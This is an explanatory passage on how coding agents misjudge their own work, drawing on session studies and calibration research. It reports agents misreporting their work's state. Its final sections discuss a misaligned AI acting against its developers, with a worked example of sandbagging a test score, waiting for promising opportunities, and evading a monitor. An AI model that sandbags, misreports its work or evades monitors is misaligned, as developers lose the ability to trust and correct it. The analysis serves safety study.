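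*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The paper reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since the rate of asking can double and still be low. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failure.

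Neither study shows what share of an agent's missed errors someone later repairs, which the project example set at 80%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It covers 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a user's objection revealed a problem. About 90% of the episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. In 23% of all episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, which makes errors harder for users to notice.

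However, the study counted an episode only if the user objected, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that the agent fixed before anyone complained. It therefore can't show whether 80% is realistic. It does cast doubt on independence, because problems tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project. Baumann and colleagues provide some evidence that users miss errors. When agents wrote nearly all the code, the code that users accepted had about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves.

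Most errors by today's agents are probably recoverable. Among nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for all of them would interrupt an agent about eight times per thousand actions. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. People also seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so agents had less supervision on tasks where they are more likely to fail.

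### An AI working against its developers

Errors of self-assessment may also have a benefit. Barkan and colleagues argue that these errors limit some of the present risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such a system attempted a large project against its developers' wishes, some steps would probably be beyond its ability, and failing at one could expose it. The system would also find it harder to make up for its poor self-knowledge. Openly asking for help could reveal the plan, a failed trial could end it, and there would be few records of similar attempts to consult.

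Another risk is sandbagging, where a system deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a system can answer 60 of 100 questions but believes it can answer 90. To score 50, it gives wrong answers to 40 of those 90 and tries its best on the other 50. About two-thirds of these are right, so it scores about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect the models they tested to miss their target score by enough for developers to notice.

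This limit may not last. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly, and in their experiment some models became much better at declining contracts after a few failures, with no further training. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train models to judge which tasks they can do, and the methods described earlier already work on small models. Any improvement that helps a system hand off the right tasks could also help it choose when to act against its users.

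A system that could wait might not need good self-assessment for every task. It could take only the most promising opportunities, and it would lose little by being so cautious if opportunities were common. This would help less with a project that has many necessary steps, because the system couldn't skip the ones it was unsure about. It also wouldn't protect the system from blind spots, which are the tasks that look most promising to it but go wrong.

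Overconfidence could also make a misaligned system more dangerous in the short run. An overconfident system would go ahead with an attempt that a well-calibrated one might decline because it expected to fail, and even a failed attempt could do harm. Early failures would warn the developers, but only if someone noticed them in time to undo the damage.

The evidence for the limit is also indirect, because Barkan and colleagues measured confidence on ordinary programming tasks. They propose repeating the measurements on tests in which models try to get past a monitor. A model that judged its chances poorly on programming tasks might do better or worse at judging them on those tests, since its abilities and its knowledge of them can both vary from task to task.
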